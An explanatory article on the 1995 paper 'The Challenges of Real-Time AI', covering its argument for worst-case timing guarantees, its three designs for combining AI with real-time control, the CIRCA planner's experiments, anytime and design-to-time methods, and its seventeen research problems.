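# "The Challenges of Real-Time AI" (1995) by Musliner, Hendler, Agrawala, Durfee, Strosnider and Paul

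## The article and its case for predictable AI

"The Challenges of Real-Time AI" is a 1995 article in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. It is about real-time AI, a field that tries to combine AI methods with guaranteed response times for machines that have to act by a deadline, such as a driverless vehicle that must brake before it hits something. The field was young, and its members did not agree on what they were trying to build. The six authors sorted the existing systems into three designs and listed seventeen research problems. They also argued that before an AI system takes control of a dangerous process, its engineers must be able to show that it will respond in time, even in the worst case.

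David Musliner, James Hendler and Ashok Agrawala worked at the University of Maryland, Edmund Durfee at the University of Michigan, and Jay Strosnider and C. J. Paul at Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote two versions of the article. The longer one, Musliner, Hendler and colleagues (1994), *The Challenges of Real-Time AI*, is a Maryland technical report from June 1994 with 22 pages and 73 references. *Computer* published their abridgement, Musliner, Hendler and colleagues (1995), *The challenges of real-time AI*, in January 1995. It has nine pages and 15 references, according to the ISI citation index.

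The article drew on meetings between AI researchers and people who built real-time systems. In 1992 the National Science Foundation granted the University of Maryland $15,000 for one of these, a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time". The grant abstract lists nuclear power plants, aircraft, hospital life support and military command among the applications. A panel on resource-bounded systems followed in June 1993, at a workshop on the engineering of knowledge-based systems. Musliner and colleagues thank the participants in both, along with contributors to a report that Kang Shin of Michigan was compiling. Musliner (1993) had already described the problem of deadlines in nearly the same sentences as the article in *CIRCA*, a Michigan dissertation that Durfee and Shin supervised.

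### What "real-time" means

In everyday speech, a real-time system is one that answers quickly, but engineers use the term for a system whose builders know in advance that its responses will meet their deadlines. Musliner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a database that answers queries within a few seconds. Its users may well call it "real-time", but it would be useless in a critical application that needs answers in milliseconds. Nobody had a rigorous way to predict that it would fail in the second setting or do well enough in the first, so by the technical definition it was never a real-time system. The confusion persisted, and when Stankovic, Son and Hansson later listed nine misconceptions about real-time databases in *Computer*, the first three equated real-time with speed.

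A deadline is the time by which a control system must respond. In a hard real-time domain, missing a deadline may cause catastrophic failure; the examples in the 1994 text are nuclear power plants, medical monitoring and aircraft control. To guarantee that a task will meet its deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on the given hardware. The scheduler, which decides what the processor works on and when, has to reserve that much time even if the task usually finishes much sooner.

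*What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) gives a small example of such a promise. A computer begins to handle any incoming signal within 30 microseconds. This alone does not guarantee when it will finish, because a second signal may interrupt work on the first. But suppose that at most two signals can overlap, that signals of the same kind arrive at least 100 microseconds apart, and that each triggers a task that needs 5 microseconds and has a deadline of 100. Two delays of 30 microseconds and two runs of 5 add up to 70, so the engineer knows before anyone switches the machine on that every task will finish in time.

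### Why testing is not enough

AI programs of the period were poorly suited to calculations of this kind. Much of the field's work involved search, which means looking through possible sequences of actions for one that leads from the present state to a goal. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A program may find a good sequence immediately or only after trying nearly all of them.

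This did little harm while AI stayed in the laboratory, but by the early 1990s it was moving into practical use. Musliner and colleagues mention programs that monitored the space shuttle's telemetry for faults during launches, and others that helped the operators of electrical power distribution centres, who received more data in an emergency than they could take in. Such programs have to meet the deadlines of the processes they serve.

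Developers at first responded by making existing AI methods faster and testing them. If a system met its deadlines in every test scenario, they considered it guaranteed. Musliner and colleagues call such systems only "coincidently real-time", citing a 1988 article in *AI Magazine* by T. J. Laffey and four co-authors. Tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, so a complex system that passes them all can still miss a deadline when its behaviours interact in untested ways or it meets a situation outside the tests. Where a late response could kill someone or cost an unacceptable amount of money, Musliner and colleagues conclude that developers must use the rigorous design methods of real-time research to guarantee deadlines in the worst case. The printed article's abstract in the ISI index repeats this conclusion, "particularly for mission-critical assignments".

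The authors argue this from principle and do not describe an accident, although a suitable example existed. Vardanega's lecture slides, *Real-Time Systems* (2014), cite the first flight of the space shuttle in April 1981, when a brief overload had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring as the computers started up, and did occur. A fault with those odds will go undetected in a few dozen test runs more often than not. Hendler's research group at the University of Maryland likewise argued on its web page, *Real-Time A.I.*, that where failure may be catastrophic, testing alone cannot establish that a controller behaves adequately.

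These arguments all predate the 1994 report. In *"Fast" Is Not "Real-Time"*, O'Reilly and Cromarty (1985) complained that AI researchers avoided time limits by working on simplified problems, and that people in different application areas used "real-time" in contradictory ways. They proposed a formal definition and derived design requirements from it. Stankovic (1988), in *Misconceptions about real-time computing*, addressed the same confusion across computing, including AI. The 1994 report cites him for the judgement that coincidental performance is unacceptable in mission-critical systems.

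Waiting for faster computers did not look promising either. In November 1989 the US Air Force sponsored a workshop on real-time AI in California, which Durfee attended. In the preface to its proceedings, Erman (1990), *Intelligent Real-Time Problem Solving*, the Air Force's organisers wrote that the demands of real-time applications were growing faster than processor speeds, and that the technology was at least a generation behind what those applications needed. Musliner and his co-authors mainly brought order to this literature. They began with the case for guarantees and followed it with a classification of designs and a research agenda addressed to both communities.

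### Why the older real-time methods fall short too

Existing real-time methods can provide guarantees without AI, but they were developed for simple, well-understood settings, in which a fixed set of tasks repeats with known execution times and arrival patterns. An aircraft's control system fits this model poorly because it has different work to do during take-off, cruising and landing. Scheduling every task from every phase all the time would waste the processor's capacity or overload it. Engineers therefore gave such systems modes, each with its own set of tasks, and let the system switch between them.

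Switching modes works when someone can list the modes beforehand. Musliner and colleagues contrast this with the Mars rover that NASA was then proposing. At a distance of about 15 light-minutes, a warning from the rover and the reply from Earth would take half an hour in total, so nobody could steer it remotely. The rover would have to deal on its own with blocked routes and with hazards, such as sand-pits, that its sensors could not detect directly. This would require route planning and other reasoning that AI had studied for decades but conventional real-time systems lacked.

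Stankovic and Ramamritham, writing from the real-time side, had made a similar point using the example of a team of robots on Mars. Designers of a small system can force its surroundings to behave predictably, for instance by limiting an assembly line to five items a minute. They warned that treating Mars the same way would make the robots too inflexible to react to anything unexpected.

### What the combined system must do

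Musliner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limits on an agent, meaning any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its processors have finite speed and memory, so it cannot reason through everything. They call this limit "bounded rationality", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Its sensors and motors also have limited range, field of view, strength and accuracy. They call this second limit "bounded reactivity", a term from earlier work by Musliner, Durfee and Shin on CIRCA, a control architecture that keeps AI and real-time computation in separate subsystems. A faster processor eases the first limit but does not improve the sensors or motors.

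Within these limits, the agent has to perform tasks ranging from emergency reflexes to long searches. Musliner et al. require it to run continuously for extended periods, cope with uncertain or missing data, and concentrate its resources on the most critical events. It must handle both scheduled and unscheduled events with guaranteed response times. It must also degrade gracefully. When overloaded, it should lower its goals or change its methods, and when a part fails, it should recover and resume normal work.

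The article takes its running example, a hospital intensive-care unit, from Guardian, a project led by Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford University. At the time, each device attached to a patient had its own controller. If the patient went into shock, several alarms sounded. The patient got worse while the staff were on their way, and the staff then lost more time working out what had happened, why, and what to do.

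"The Challenges of Real-Time AI" describes a hypothetical single controller that combines all the sensor readings, which arrive at different rates. It could make small adjustments early, such as changing a respirator's feed rate, and perhaps prevent the crisis. If shock came anyway, it would have a diagnosis and suggested treatments ready when the staff reached the room. If emergency surgery looked likely, it could begin the preparations, such as reducing a particular gas in the ventilator.

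A conventional real-time controller could not do this, because the diagnosis may depend on the patient's history, the recent operation, and impressions that doctors have recorded in words. A conventional diagnostic program could reason about all of that, but it could not keep up with the sensors or reliably produce a plan when blood pressure suddenly dropped. The example describes a desired system that had not been tested, and it shows why both abilities are needed.

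### How far a guarantee reaches

A controller can meet every deadline and still give the wrong treatment. Musliner and colleagues write that tested systems lack proof of "logically adequate responses in time", a standard that covers content as well as timing. But the scheduling methods they want to borrow establish only the timing. One way to meet a deadline is to use a method that improves its answer step by step and can be stopped at any time. They concede that significant advances were still needed before anyone could be sure that the answer available at the deadline would be good enough. How good it has to be depends on the patient. For someone with severe breathing difficulty, even part of a plan is useful if it begins by raising respirator pressure and calling for staff, but for a stable patient they consider it ill-advised to act on an unfinished plan.

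The timing guarantee also depends on conditions. Stankovic and Ramamritham write that predictability "is always subject to the underlying assumptions being made". They describe a system with 100 repeating tasks whose designers fix the whole schedule in advance. The designers remove caches, which speed up memory access, and virtual memory, which extends memory, because both make instruction times vary. The system meets all its deadlines as long as nothing breaks and the worst-case times are correct.

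The most serious difficulty for the argument is that guarantees depend on assumptions, and Musliner and colleagues want guarantees in environments where such assumptions are least safe. They themselves describe these environments as full of incompletely modelled dynamics, unpredictable agents and failures. Their demand for graceful degradation partly addresses the problem, since it allows for overloads and faults, but a system can prepare only for kinds of trouble that somebody has foreseen. A worst-case proof is still better than a test record, because it covers every case within its assumptions and requires the engineer to write them down where others can dispute them.

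Worst-case figures can also be too pessimistic to use. In another of Stankovic and Ramamritham's examples, a job has two parts, and whenever one takes longer the other takes less. The two together always need 10 seconds, but either alone may need 9. Adding the worst cases gives 18 seconds, so an engineer with a 12-second deadline would reject a design that works. They also thought that designers treated too many tasks as critical. Only 25 of the tasks in the 100-task system were critical, and a weaker requirement might be enough for the others, such as having 97 percent of the non-critical tasks with strict deadlines finish on time.

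For complex activities, Stankovic and Ramamritham proposed guaranteeing only that a simple fallback action could bring the system to a safe state by the deadline. Let *D* be the deadline and *C* the fallback's worst-case time. The system reserves time for the fallback and lets the main computation run until a moment *D′* no later than *D − C*. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the fallback needs 20, the fallback takes over if the main computation has not finished by 80 milliseconds. The main computation's worst-case time does not need to be known, so it could be an AI search of any length. The method requires a safe state, and Stankovic and Ramamritham did not extend it to critical tasks, which must finish by their deadlines whatever happens.

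Musliner and colleagues called the existing systems "a strong initial effort" but said they did not yet coordinate guaranteed reactions with deliberate reasoning in the full sense of "real-time AI". They attributed this shortfall to how designers had combined the two.

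## Three ways to join AI to guaranteed deadlines

Musliner and colleagues sort real-time AI systems by where the AI runs. In embedded AI, the AI runs inside a real-time system as a task with a deadline, like the others. In embedded real-time, the AI is the main system, and fast reflexes can override it. In the cooperative approach, an AI subsystem and a real-time subsystem run side by side and exchange messages. Durfee had used a similar classification in 1990, and the 1994 report adds the performance goal behind each design, because the three offer different guarantees. Musliner and colleagues concede that the categories are somewhat artificial, since many working systems mix them.

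### Embedded AI

Embedded AI is the simplest of the three designs. The AI program shares the processor with ordinary control tasks, and one scheduler reserves time for all of them. If this works, the system applies all its reasoning to each decision and still meets the deadline. Musliner and colleagues call this "intelligent in real-time" and consider it the most intuitive meaning of "real-time AI".

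The scheduler has to reserve the worst-case execution time, which is a problem when that is much longer than the average. A task that takes at most *C* milliseconds and runs once every *T* milliseconds needs a share *C/T* of the processor, and the shares add up to the utilization, *U = ΣC/T*. In an example with invented figures, a controller has two monitoring tasks, one taking 10 ms every 50 ms and the other 20 ms every 100 ms. Together they need 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the processor. A diagnosis search also runs every 1,000 ms, taking 30 ms on average but 900 ms in the worst case.

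Reserving 900 ms for the search brings *U* to 1.3, which no scheduler can accommodate because it exceeds the processor's capacity by 30 percent, although average use would be only 0.43. A processor twice as fast would lower the reserved share to 0.65 but would be idle almost four-fifths of the time. The worst case for this search is only 30 times its average, and real searches can be much worse. Musliner writes in his dissertation that a planning program's worst case may be several orders of magnitude longer than its average, and that programs that learn may have no upper limit on their running time.

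Designers can instead cap the search. A limit of 300 ms lowers *U* to 0.70. Under rate-monotonic scheduling, the tasks that run most often have priority and can interrupt the others. By a standard theorem, three independent tasks scheduled this way will always meet their deadlines if *U* is no more than 3(2^(1/3) − 1), or about 0.78, so the capped system will meet its deadlines. The bound is conservative here because each period is a multiple of the shorter ones. The tasks would still meet their deadlines at *U* = 1, which would allow a cap of 600 ms. But with any cap below 900 ms, the search will sometimes stop without a diagnosis, and the designers have to decide what the controller does then.

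The 1994 report gives three groups of systems that fit this design. The first group uses bounded search. An example is the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which chooses among procedures its designers wrote in advance. The second group does not search. It includes the subsumption architecture, devised by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which connects many small modules that turn sensor readings almost directly into movements. It also includes REX/Gapps, which compiles a description of an agent's goals into a fixed program that responds in constant time. The third group uses anytime algorithms, which can stop at any deadline with whatever answer they have reached.

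"The Challenges of Real-Time AI" argues that reactive systems such as the subsumption architecture leave out the search that distinguishes AI from simple algorithms, and calls them convenient formulations of traditional control systems. It also questions their timing, because a subsumption robot runs as fast as it can, but nobody has shown that this is fast enough for its surroundings. The robot also needs a processor for every behaviour, including those it is not using.

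"The Challenges of Real-Time AI" describes a further compromise called CROPS5, in which a rule-based AI program runs only when the guaranteed control tasks leave the processor free. A long search therefore cannot delay the control tasks. The AI does separate work, which may finish late, and does not direct the control tasks.

### Embedded real-time

In an embedded real-time system, the AI normally takes as long as it needs to choose an action, but certain situations trigger a reflex that bypasses deliberation. The design suits settings where emergencies are rare. It places no limit on the complexity of the AI methods, and a single program stays in control throughout.

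The main example is Soar, a general AI architecture that stores its knowledge as rules. Soar normally applies all the rules that match the current situation, repeats this until no new ones match, and only then decides what to do. If the rules do not determine a choice, it starts a search. Hero-Soar, a version for controlling a robot, has special rules that it acts on as soon as they match. The 1994 report also lists RT-1, an interruptible problem-solving system.

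A reflex may take a known time, but the program still has to recognize that the reflex is needed. Soar does this by matching its rules against the situation, and it adds new rules as it learns, so the matching time is hard to bound. Musliner and colleagues acknowledge a recent experiment with 100,000 learned rules, which suggested that matching need not slow down much in some cases. Even then, Musliner notes, a reflex that has to wait for repeated rounds of matching would take an unknown time, because the number of rounds varies. Rules that trigger movements directly avoid this wait, but Soar cannot inspect or change them, so its deliberation has no control over its fastest actions.

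PRS appears under this heading as well as under embedded AI, because its behavior depends on how its designers write its procedures. If every procedure uses strictly limited search, the response time is predictable and PRS is an embedded-AI system. If the designers leave ordinary reasoning open-ended and add predictable procedures for emergencies, an urgent input interrupts the reasoning, and PRS is an embedded real-time system.

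François Ingrand and Michael Georgeff, who worked on PRS, showed that it detects every event within a bounded time, given certain assumptions about how often events occur and how the procedures are written. Musliner points out that further events can keep interrupting the response to an earlier one, so without stricter limits PRS cannot guarantee that the response will finish by a deadline.

### The cooperative approach

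In the cooperative approach, the real-time subsystem handles everything urgent, while the AI subsystem, which doesn't have to meet deadlines, works out what the real-time subsystem should do. Musliner and colleagues call this being "intelligent about real-time". In an intensive-care unit, for example, the AI might spend several minutes deciding which signs to monitor and how often, while the real-time subsystem continued the existing checks on schedule. The two subsystems must be able to exchange messages, but nothing the AI does may delay the guaranteed tasks. The real-time subsystem can also run AI methods if their worst-case times are known, so any progress in embedded AI would benefit cooperative systems too.

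The 1994 report describes two systems at opposite ends of this category. The first, DR/MARUTI, combines a set of reflexes called Dynamic Reaction with MARUTI, an operating system that guarantees any job it accepts will finish on time. All the reflexes run at once, and the AI adjusts how they combine when they conflict, for instance when one calls for more respirator flow and another for less. This assumes enough computing power to guarantee every reflex all the time. According to Musliner's dissertation, DR/MARUTI could not work out its own scheduling requirements or revise them when resources ran short. The second system, CIRCA, guarantees only the reactions currently needed, which its AI subsystem chooses.

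Hendler and Agrawala built DR/MARUTI, and Musliner and Durfee built CIRCA with Shin. The paper's view that embedded designs suit only limited domains, and that the cooperative approach removes some of their constraints, therefore comes from people with a stake in it. Musliner and colleagues do admit, however, that existing cooperative systems "remain largely master-slave systems", in which the real-time side carries out plans that the AI sends. They expected planning, scheduling and execution to become more closely integrated in the long term, but did not know how.

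### How CIRCA makes and runs a plan

CIRCA automates work that engineers normally do by hand. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes a cooperative system as a conventional real-time system joined to its designer, with an AI program in the designer's role. The example is a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm fails if it leaves a part at the end of the belt until the next one pushes it off. It also has to press a button within a fixed time whenever an emergency light comes on. If a part has an unfamiliar shape, the arm can put it on a table until the AI has worked out how to pack it.

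The system's human designers first supply a world model, which consists of possible states of the world and the transitions between them. Some transitions are events that can occur at any moment, such as the light coming on. Others are processes that take at least a known minimum time, such as the arrival of the next part. The rest are the robot's own actions, for which CIRCA can calculate a maximum time. One state represents failure.

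The planner must ensure that the robot always acts before a process can lead to failure. It builds its plans from small tasks, each of which tests for a condition and acts if the condition holds. In the worst case, the condition arises just after a test has begun, and the robot detects it only when the task next runs. If the task runs every *T* seconds and takes at most *C*, the longest delay is *T + C*, which must be shorter than the minimum time to failure. In one plan, the task of placing a rectangular part in the box needs 0.2 seconds for the test and 2.5 for the movement, so *C* is 2.7 seconds. The planner calculated that this task had to run at least every 11.2 seconds, which makes the longest delay 13.9 seconds.

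Responding to an emergency can take several steps. In one of Musliner's examples, the arm has ten seconds to press the button, but if it is carrying a part when the light comes on, it has to stop and put the part down first. The planner subtracts the longest possible delay of each step from the ten seconds to calculate how much time remains for the next. If some event could cause failure instantly, no plan would be safe, because the robot would have no time to react.

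The planner searches forward from the starting state, adding actions wherever failure threatens and going back to try others when it reaches a dead end. Each action it chooses rules out some states, so it does not need to examine them all. Eleven features describe the robot's world, and their values can combine in 5,120 ways. For one version of the problem, the planner examined 330 states and produced a plan under which only 158 could occur.

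A finished plan keeps the world within a set of states from which neither events nor the passage of time can lead to failure. This frees the AI from deadlines, because the old plan can keep the robot safe for as long as the AI needs to prepare a new one. But CIRCA is useful only where the surroundings allow the system to stall. A mobile robot can usually stop and wait, and the arm can stack unfamiliar parts on the table. CIRCA's ability to choose among reactions brings no benefit where safety depends on watching for every possible danger all the time.

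The scheduler then arranges the tasks in a repeating cycle. CIRCA's tasks cannot interrupt one another, so low utilization does not ensure that they fit. In Musliner's example, one task takes 4 seconds and must run every 10 seconds, and another takes 5 seconds and must run every 50. The scheduler can alternate them. If the second task took 7 seconds, utilization would be only 0.54, but no schedule would work, because the first task leaves gaps of at most 6 seconds.

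The real-time subsystem repeats the cycle continuously, testing each condition and acting where necessary. It accepts no interrupts, and even reads messages from the AI as a scheduled task. When a task finishes early, the subsystem uses the spare time for useful reactions that the plan does not guarantee. The subsystem's overhead was about 70 microseconds per task. However, the prototype ran under Unix, which can pause a program unpredictably, so it could not strictly enforce its deadlines. Musliner found a suitable real-time operating system but did not move the prototype to it.

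### When no schedule fits

If the scheduler fails to find a schedule, CIRCA can look for another plan or relax its requirements. It can stop guaranteeing a less important reaction, use a quicker but cruder method, or change the surroundings, for example by slowing the conveyor. The system could predict many effects of such changes from its model, but in the 1993 prototype a person had to choose which change to make.

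Musliner tested several of these compromises on the simulated arm. A precise method of placing parts took 4 seconds, and a coarser one took 2.5 but needed an inch of clearance around each part. With the coarser method, the scheduler could handle more frequent parts and alarms, but the arm packed the box less tightly. In 100 trials with parts arriving in random order, it filled 59 percent of the box on average, compared with 70 percent using the precise method, and packed 26 parts instead of 45.

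In another test, the planner ignored the emergency light. It then had to examine only 106 states instead of 330, and the robot could handle a part every 27 seconds instead of every 33. But the robot would no longer respond to an emergency, so this choice makes sense only if emergencies are very unlikely or missing one does little harm.

A third experiment kept the emergency guarantee but no longer guaranteed that no part would fall off the belt. Musliner expected more parts to fall as they arrived faster, but at first many sometimes fell even when they arrived slowly. Without the second guarantee, the planner ranked parts on the belt and parts on the table equally, and an arbitrary tie-break sent the arm to the table. Alarms every 25 seconds kept interrupting the arm, which put its part back, pressed the button and picked up the same part again while new parts fell off the belt.

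The robot was doing what the revised plan allowed and had broken none of the remaining guarantees, which shows how little one can predict from a guarantee about behaviour outside its scope. Musliner then gave priority to the belt and varied the interval between alarms from 25 to 30 seconds, so that alarms and parts would not become synchronised. After that, the robot did better when parts arrived slowly, as he had expected.

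These experiments are good evidence that CIRCA could find plans and trade one goal against another, but much weaker evidence that it could meet deadlines on a real robot, because the simulator's clock was unreliable. A movement set to last three seconds could take from three to fifteen. Musliner also had to adjust the arrival rates by hand for each experiment.

### Dependence on the world model

Like other real-time guarantees, CIRCA's depend on their assumptions. In Musliner's words, they are "only as good as its environment model". If the designers leave out a danger or overestimate the time available, the planner can produce a valid proof for a plan that fails. Musliner still thinks the guarantees are worth having, and compares CIRCA to a way of sending data that corrects all known types of transmission error. Unknown types may still occur, but that is no reason to send vital data without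 correction.

One of Musliner's own examples shows how easily a model can go wrong. A system about to demolish a building checks sensors on the doors to make sure nobody is inside, but someone could walk in between the check and the explosion. His solution is to place the sensors in a ring several metres from the building. If nobody has crossed the ring, nobody can reach the doors for the next few seconds, so the system can safely act within that time. The 1993 version of CIRCA could not detect such gaps between sensing and acting, so its designers had to find them. It also relied on other mechanisms to detect and correct faults in its hardware and sensors.

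Later versions of CIRCA added formal verification, which checks mathematically that a plan avoids failure in the modelled world. This only partly solved the problem, because verification could not reveal a danger that was missing from the model.

By 2008 the research had also extended the guarantees to groups of CIRCA agents that negotiated with one another. The limitations of requiring complete guarantees had become clear by then, because the original planner had to prepare for every event in its model, however improbable, and could run out of processor time. Newer versions could account for the likelihood of events and of actions' outcomes.

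## The seventeen research problems it set

Each of the three designs relies on techniques that did not exist in 1994 or worked only in simple cases. Musliner and colleagues turned these gaps into seventeen research problems, seven for real-time systems specialists and ten for AI researchers.

| Field | Problem | What researchers had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Scheduler feedback | How a scheduler can report which task prevents a workable schedule |
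| Real-time | Scheduling iterative tasks | How to divide time among tasks whose answers improve as they run |
| Real-time | Communication | How AI and real-time tasks can exchange messages without delaying guaranteed work |
| Real-time | Scenario swapping (mode switching) | How to replace a running schedule without missing a deadline |
| Real-time | Real-time task languages | How to describe a task so that one program can plan with it and another can run it on time |
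| Real-time | Non-real-time tasks | How to run long AI computations beside guaranteed tasks |
| Real-time | Enhanced task specifications | How to use extra facts about tasks, such as that two of them never run together |
| AI | Reduction of search variance | How to bring a search's worst-case time closer to its average |
| AI | Incremental and approximate problem-solving | How to get a rough answer quickly and then improve it |
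| AI | Customized problem-solving | How to choose among several methods for the same problem |
| AI | Precomputing | How to solve likely problems before they arise |
| AI | Representing, planning, and learning reactions | How to create fast reactions whose behaviour engineers can prove |
| AI | Utility-based modeling | How to weigh actions when information is incomplete |
| AI | Temporal representation and reasoning | How to allow for the time that tests and actions take |
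| AI | Representation and prediction of processes | How to predict gradual changes and notice when they go wrong |
| AI | Concurrent planning and execution | How to start acting before the plan is complete |
| AI | Multi-agent reasoning and commitment | How promises between agents create deadlines, and when agents can renegotiate them |

### Making search predictable

The 1994 report lists three ways from *A Structured View of Real-Time Problem Solving* (Strosnider and Paul, 1994) to reduce the gap between a search's average and worst-case times. Pruning removes parts of the search that cannot contain a solution. Ordering tries the most promising possibilities first. Scoping limits how many steps ahead the program looks before it chooses an action.

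These techniques affect the worst case differently. Suppose a treatment plan has six steps with ten possible actions at each, which makes a million possible sequences. If medical knowledge rules out all but three actions at each step, pruning leaves 3^6 = 729 sequences. Ordering may put a good plan near the top of the list, but in the worst case the program still tries all million. If the program looks only two steps ahead, it compares 100 sequences before each action and 600 over the whole plan, but it may choose an action that looks good for two steps and then leads to a dead end.

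Richard Korf's search method RTA* uses limited lookahead. According to Garvey and Lesser's *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (1993), it sets the depth of each search from the total time allowed and an estimate of how many moves remain. This tightly controls the time per move, but the quality of the moves depends on how well the program can estimate its distance from the goal.

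Musliner and colleagues hoped to restrict the search for a treatment in intensive care so tightly that the system could schedule a complete new search every time the patient's condition changed. Existing systems achieved less. *Reducing Problem-Solving Variance to Improve Predictability* (Paul, Acharya and colleagues, 1991) examined the sources of variation in running time, using CROPS5 and an aircraft collision-avoidance system as its example. CROPS5 guaranteed response times for the conventional control tasks but not for the AI. Musliner notes that engineers had verified these guarantees by hand, because CROPS5 could not reason about its own timing.

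### Trading quality for time

If a search cannot finish in time, an anytime algorithm can still meet the deadline with a worse answer. The diagnosis component of Guardian, the intensive-care project, worked this way. It started with all possible faults and a default action, then ran tests that narrowed the faults to smaller and smaller groups, each with its own recommended action. When interrupted, it returned the action for the smallest group it had reached.

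The value of an unfinished answer depends on how it will be used. Garvey and Lesser report an example by Eric Horvitz, in which a program sorts tasks by priority and may have to stop early. Mergesort has a much better worst-case time than selection sort, but selection sort puts the most urgent tasks in place first, so it may be the better choice if the program has to stop halfway.

Designers need a performance profile to promise a certain quality by a deadline. The profile gives the expected quality for each amount of running time. Shlomo Zilberstein made one for an algorithm that shortens a travelling salesman's route by repeatedly trying random changes. He ran the algorithm on random problems and stopped it at random times. The average quality rose with time, but individual results varied. After one unit of time, the answer could fall into any of five quality bands, and the most likely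 band had a probability of only 0.38. An average profile therefore can't guarantee the quality of the answer for a particular patient.

For some algorithms, even an average is of little use. Musliner gives the example of Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by repeatedly improving a guess. To reach a precision of 0.01, it needed 4 iterations for *e^x* − 1 from a starting guess of 1, but 502 for *e^(25x)* − 1 from a starting guess of 20. In the second case, each iteration moves the guess by less than 1/25, so getting from 20 to the solution at 0 takes about 500 iterations. Predicting the time needed for a given precision therefore requires knowing both the function and the starting guess.

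Musliner sees this as the central obstacle to real-time AI. A program can guarantee that it meets its deadline by stopping when time is up, or guarantee quality by stopping when its answer is good enough. No stopping rule can guarantee both, because time may run out before the answer is good enough. The only solution is to know beforehand how much time the required quality takes, and to reserve it.

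Real-time researchers had a method for this called imprecise computation, which divides each task into a mandatory part that produces a minimally acceptable answer and an optional part that improves it. The scheduler reserves time for every mandatory part and uses whatever remains for the optional ones. This works if designers know how long the mandatory parts take and the processor has time for all of them. If the processor doesn't have enough time, the system has to drop a task or find a way to do it in less processor time.

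The value of an unfinished plan depends on the patient's condition, so the 1994 report calls for conditional performance profiles, which change with the circumstances, and for schedulers that can use them. Zilberstein and Stuart Russell had already made profiles conditional on the quality of an algorithm's input, which let them divide time among algorithms that used one another's results. Dividing the time is NP-complete in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, but it becomes manageable if each result goes to only one other algorithm.

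Alan Garvey and Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts developed an alternative to anytime algorithms called design-to-time, which they describe in *Design-to-time Real-Time Scheduling* (1993). A design-to-time system has several complete methods for each task and chooses among them according to the time available. For example, an intensive-care controller might have a slow diagnostic method based on a causal model of the body and a fast one based on simple rules.

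To compare the two approaches with invented figures, suppose that an anytime method reaches a quality of 1 − *e*^(−*t*/200) after *t* milliseconds, where 1 is a perfect answer. The design-to-time system has one method that reaches 0.60 in 50 ms and another that reaches 0.95 in 400 ms.

| Deadline | Anytime method | Design-to-time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 300 ms | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 400 ms | 0.86 | 0.95 |

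The anytime method is better for deadlines between about 183 and 400 ms, where design-to-time must use its fast method and leave the remaining time unused. At 400 ms the slow method becomes available and is better, because it spends no time producing usable intermediate answers. But if the deadline moves from 400 to 300 ms after work has begun, the slow method may have no usable answer, while the anytime method will have reached 0.78.

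An interruptible anytime method can run without a known deadline, although its designers need its profile to predict how good its result will be at a given time. Design-to-time requires the deadline and the approximate duration and quality of every method before choosing among them, but not the arrival times of new tasks. Musliner and colleagues call this need for advance information a significant weakness, though they expect a few fixed methods to be easier to measure than an anytime algorithm's whole profile.

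A method may take longer than expected, so Garvey and Lesser recommend monitoring its progress and switching to a fast fallback while there is still time to run it. The fallback in the example above needs 50 ms, so with a deadline of 400 ms, the system would have to abandon the slow method at 350 ms, before it could finish. The system would need 450 ms to let the slow method finish and still keep 50 ms in reserve.

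Garvey and Lesser tested the value of fallbacks in simulations with eight methods per task. As they removed the fastest methods one by one, the share of missed deadlines rose considerably. Average quality rose at first, because the remaining methods were better, but then fell because late tasks scored zero. Even a little monitoring prevented many missed deadlines, especially when the scheduler underestimated how long tasks would take. The simulation did not count the processor time that monitoring would take in a real system.

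They also applied design-to-time to a simulated tracking system that had to warn a fish within six sensor cycles if a duck was attacking it. When processing time became scarce, the system postponed tracking a pigeon, a task with no deadline. With even less time, it interpreted the sensor data more coarsely, and as a last resort it stopped looking for new objects. This protected the deadline for the known duck, but meant ignoring any other duck that arrived.

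### Preparing ahead

A system can do some of its work before an emergency, when there is more time. Musliner and colleagues suggest that the intensive-care system prepare treatment plans for likely complications, store them, and adapt the relevant one to the patient when something goes wrong. If a detailed diagnosis turns out to need several minutes, the system could first stabilize the patient with a stored plan and then continue the diagnosis.

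Stored plans replace a long search with a quick retrieval, but someone has to anticipate the complication. The system also has to recognize which plan fits and adapt it, and adapting it may take an unpredictable time. A guarantee would have to cover both steps. Another prototype, by Piero Bonissone and Peter Halverson, evaluated its plans in advance and chose among them at run time according to the time available. Garvey and Lesser observe that people working on actual applications often moved as much reasoning as possible to the design stage.

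A system could also learn its reactions. In the 1994 report's example, it learns to increase the respirator rate when blood pressure falls because this has helped before. In the same entry on the list, Musliner and colleagues also require "predictable, provably-correct behavior", but past success does not prove that a reaction is correct. They don't explain how to check a reaction after the system has learned it.

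A learning system also has to act before it has learned enough. Oren Etzioni built one that estimated the usefulness and running time of its methods from repeated use. Garvey and Lesser note that poor performance while the system is learning would be unacceptable in many real-time settings, and suggest finishing the learning at design time. The intensive-care controller would then learn from records or simulations, and engineers would have a fixed set of reactions to examine.

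### Linking the planner and the scheduler

If a scheduler reports only that a plan's tasks don't fit together, the planner has to guess what to change. Suppose heart monitoring takes 30 ms every 50 ms, ventilator control 20 ms every 100 ms, and long-term diagnosis 60 ms every 200 ms. The utilization is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, so no schedule is possible.

In Musliner and colleagues' version of this case, the scheduler identifies heart monitoring as the most severe constraint. If the patient is stable, the planner can halve the monitoring frequency, which in the figures above lowers utilization to 0.8. If the patient needs close monitoring, the planner can drop the long-term diagnosis instead, which also lowers utilization to 0.8. The scheduler cannot make this choice itself because it has no information about the patient. *A Software Architecture for Hard Real-Time Execution of Automatically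 Synthesized Plans* (Schoppers, 1994) describes a related idea, a feedback loop that adjusts the demand for computation to the resources available.

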